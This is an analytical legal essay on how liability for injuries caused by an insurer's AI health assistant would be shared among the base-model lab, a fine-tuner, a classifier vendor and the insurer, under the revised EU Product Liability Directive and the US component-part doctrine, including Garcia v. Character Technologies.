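The insurer and B are *jointly and severally* liable, so the member can collect the full amount from either one. This puts the risk of B's insolvency on the insurer instead of the member. Suppose a court awards her €400,000 and holds the insurer 25% responsible and B 75%, but B has only €50,000. She can collect everything from the insurer, which then recovers €50,000 from B and bears the other €350,000. If each defendant owed only its own share, she would get €100,000 from the insurer and €50,000 from B, and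 lose €250,000.

National law governs how a company that has paid compensation can recover it from the others. However, a software maker with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets can ask the integrator to waive this right by contract. If B is that small, the insurer should check B's terms for this waiver before signing. A liability cap in B's contract still applies between the two companies, but no contract term can limit what either owes the member.

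### Free and open-source models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If B builds a model of this kind into a product it sells, the injured person can hold B, but not the model's developer, liable for the model's defects.

A model doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free. The European Union treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. It also treats software supplied in exchange for personal data as commercial, unless the developer uses the data only for purposes such as security. Uploading a model to an open repository doesn't by itself make the supply commercial. A university lab would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service might not be.

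It is also unclear which open-weight models count as open source here. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. An open-weight model doesn't fit that description well if its developer keeps the training code secret, or restricts large customers as Moonshot does with Kimi K3. The AI Act's open-source exemption has different conditions, so a lab could qualify for one exemption but not the other.

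### Why control over updates extends liability

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market, on the assumption that it no longer controlled the product after that. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected service or a substantial modification, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control.

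A manufacturer has *control* if it can supply updates, or if it authorises someone else to supply a component or an update. C can retrain its classifier at any time, so it stays liable for defects it introduces years after signing the contract. The insurer is also liable for those defects, even though C never told it about the update, because it chose to connect C's classifier and presents it as part of the assistant. This is hard on the insurer, but otherwise the member's claim could depend on when C retrained its classifier.

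Lab A can't change a copy that B has already downloaded, but it can publish a corrected version. A claimant might argue that this counts as an ability to supply updates, and the text is unclear on whether it does.

The law blog Product Law Perspective applies the same limits to the *development-risk defence*, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This seems mistaken, because Article 11(2) restricts only the defence about later defects. Member states may still remove the development-risk defence for particular kinds of product.

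### What the injured person must prove

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product exists to prevent damage, like a smoke alarm, failing to do so counts towards finding it defective, which is a risk for anyone selling a safety classifier. A newer and better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

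Few members could analyse a language model, so the directive lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. The order can cover documents that the defendant must compile, so the insurer might have to produce a table of every component version behind the disputed answer. If the insurer refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

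The second form of help applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely for the court to presume it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof this difficult, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but will need good logs to do so.

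The disclosure rules bind only the parties to the case, and national law governs access to evidence held by others. A member who sues only the insurer may be unable to get C's records, so she has reason to sue C as well. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The insurer may therefore need to keep its records for far longer than the six months the AI Act requires.

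### Which countries are ready

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. In March, Gibson Dunn found that only Germany and the Netherlands had published proposals. By June, about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Germany's parliament was due to vote on its product liability reform on 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the governing coalition reported that parliament passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria finished its public consultation on 12 November, but five days before the deadline the government still hadn't sent a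 bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Wolf Theiss describes uneven progress in central and south-eastern Europe and expects procedural rules to differ between countries (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person there can't rely on the directive alone to sue a company, because an EU directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim against the state for the delay. The insurer's lawyers therefore need to check the Irish legislation.

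### The American component-part doctrine

American product liability is mostly state law, and states differ on whether software is a product. Under the *component-part doctrine*, the supplier of a part can be liable in two situations for harm caused by the finished product. One is that the part itself was defective and caused the harm. The other is that the supplier was substantially involved in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A supplier of a sound part that somebody else misused is normally not liable.

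A federal court in Florida applied this doctrine to a language model in the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

The founders of Character Technologies had built a language model called LaMDA at Google. Google declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left in 2021 to start their company. Garcia alleged that the app's model was first built at Google, that Google contributed technology and intellectual property, and that the app couldn't have run without Google's cloud hardware.

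In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against Google proceed on both branches of the doctrine. At this stage, the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The claims survived because Garcia alleged that the product contained Google's own technology. The court reasoned that Google wouldn't have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

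The court's reasoning about integration is weaker. It relied largely on Google's supply of cloud hardware, but renting computers to a customer isn't obviously the same as helping to design its product. The court also cited an earlier case in which a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker did not substantially participate in integrating them. If other courts adopted the broader view, hosting companies could become defendants whenever an application on their servers caused an injury.

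The court also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly aided Character Technologies, based on alleged internal warnings about LaMDA. At that stage, it declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* notes that the court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of alleged design defects in the app.

In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google said that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component. The court's ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but it doesn't bind other courts.

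### Cases and laws since Garcia

Later lawsuits have mostly targeted companies that run their own models. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI generated (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His injury resembles the kind an insurer should fear, but OpenAI supplied both the model and the application, so there is no separate component maker to sue.

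On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues also point to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in 2024 allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI hiring tool had acted as the employer's agent. A court could use that theory to hold a supplier liable without treating its software as a product, though the theory fits a vendor that makes decisions for its customer better than one that sells a fine-tune.

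California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that others share the fault. B could therefore argue that the insurer's adapter caused an error, but not that the model acted on its own. Colorado's new law also covers some modifiers, though it mostly concerns disclosure.

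### Three defects in the insurer's assistant

Suppose the insurer launches a new assistant in Ireland and the United States in 2027, and that Irish law matches the directive by then. In three separate cases, a member ends up in hospital.

In the first case, lab A's base model learned from outdated documents that people need approval before emergency care, so a member with stroke symptoms waits for approval. In the second, a member asks how to combine her blood thinner with leftover tablets. Lab A's model would have sent her to a pharmacist, but B's fine-tune gives her a schedule. In the third, the main model drafts a wrong insulin dose. C's old classifier would have blocked it, but C retrained the classifier without notice, and the new version lets the answer through.

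| Defect | Whom she can sue in the EU | Whom she can sue in the US | Who can recover from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the base model | Insurer and B; lab A if its release was commercial | Insurer, B and perhaps lab A | Insurer from B; either from lab A only if lab A is liable too |
| Refusals weakened by the fine-tune | Insurer and B | Insurer and B | Insurer from B, less its own share |
| Silent classifier update | Insurer and C; B for the wrong draft | Insurer, C and B | Insurer from C and B |

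**The base model.** In a claim against the insurer, the Irish member must show that the assistant was unsafe and that its answer injured her, but not which component was to blame. To win against lab A, she must show that the base model was itself defective and made the assistant defective. Lab A will reply that it released a general-purpose model and that the fault lies in the assistant's design, which is a defence under Article 11. If lab A's release was exempt, B and the insurer bear the whole loss, with little hope of recovering it under an open-source licence that disclaims all warranties.

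B might try its own defence, since a company that substantially modifies a product isn't liable if the damage relates to a part the modification didn't affect. But ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so it is hard to see what that part would be. In any case, B sold the result as its own component.

The American member has a harder case against lab A. The distinction in *Garcia* helps her, because B used lab A's actual weights, not just a similar design. But lab A took no part in the integration, so she must prove that the model was defective when lab A released it. Courts may also be reluctant to treat one false belief in a general-purpose model as a product defect.

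The best evidence about the fine-tune is the insurer's pre-release comparison of lab A's model and B's on the same requests. Lab A can use it to show that the refusals worked when it supplied the model. B's training used thousands of times too little compute to make B a model provider under the AI Act, but it may still count as a substantial modification under the directive, which has no compute threshold. Under the directive's general test, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee and also raises the risk.

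The same comparison can also be evidence against the insurer, which saw the refusal rate drop and released the assistant anyway. That evidence makes little difference to the Irish member's claim, since liability is strict. If her case were in the United States, she could use it to show that the insurer was negligent. In either country, B could use it to reduce what it owes the insurer.

**The classifier.** The member has to show that the assistant gave her an unsafe dose. To hold C liable, she must also show that its classifier failed to provide the protection people could expect from it. The insurer's nightly control tests could help by showing when the scores changed. C can't avoid liability in Ireland by arguing that its classifier was sound when the contract began. Because B's fine-tune or the insurer's adapter produced the wrong dose, a court might well divide the loss among all three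 companies.

The insurer may have an easier claim in contract. If C promised to announce every retraining, the insurer can prove a breach from the dates alone, without proving that the new classifier was defective. It would still have to show that it would have caught the problem if C had announced the retraining.

The American results also depend on how the member is insured. If she has her plan through an employer, ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, may block her state-law claims against the insurer and limit her largely to the benefits the plan owed her. Many states have also cut back joint and several liability, so she may bear the risk that B can't pay.

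### Upstream, downstream or both

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, including some claims for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets duties and fines, and fines don't compensate people who are harmed, such as the stroke patient who waited for approval.

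The charger comparison fits a company that makes the whole product better than it fits a chain of four companies. Only Lab A can repair a flaw at its source, and it has less reason to look for such flaws if it never pays for the harm they cause. A large lab can probably also afford insurance more easily than most integrators.

The argument is weaker for open-weight developers, since lab A earns nothing from a free download. If lab A had to insure every possible use, it might stop publishing weights and sell access through an API instead. Integrators could then no longer inspect the model, fine-tune it freely or keep an old version. Small developers would probably stop publishing weights first, since a large company can spread the cost of insurance over its other products.

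Placing liability downstream avoids this and gives the insurer a good reason to test. But a small integrator may be unable to find a rare flaw in someone else's model, let alone repair it. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for companies that deploy AI agents could discourage their use unless those companies have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They are promoting a legal registry for agents as part of the solution, so they benefit if the problem looks large. Still, insurers must be able to price what they cover.

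Under ordinary negligence law, companies that took reasonable care would not be liable. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether this is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to other people. The same question arises for the insurer's assistant. If everyone in the chain tested carefully and a member was still injured, she would bear the loss under negligence law, even though the companies chose to release the product and she had no way of checking it.

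Joint liability seems the best of the three for injured people. The member sues the company she knows, and the companies, which hold the logs and the contracts, argue afterwards about each one's share of the liability. The drawbacks are that suppliers sue each other more and a solvent company sometimes pays for an insolvent one. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users when someone misuses an advanced model.

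The companies should divide the final liability according to who could have prevented the harm. The European Union leaves most of this to national law and contracts. Its exceptions for open-source developers and small software makers are sensible, but their effects can combine. If lab A is exempt and the insurer has waived recovery against B, the insurer pays for a flaw that began two steps upstream. A large insurer can absorb the loss, but a start-up with the same contracts might go bankrupt and leave the member with nothing. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for such victims, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.
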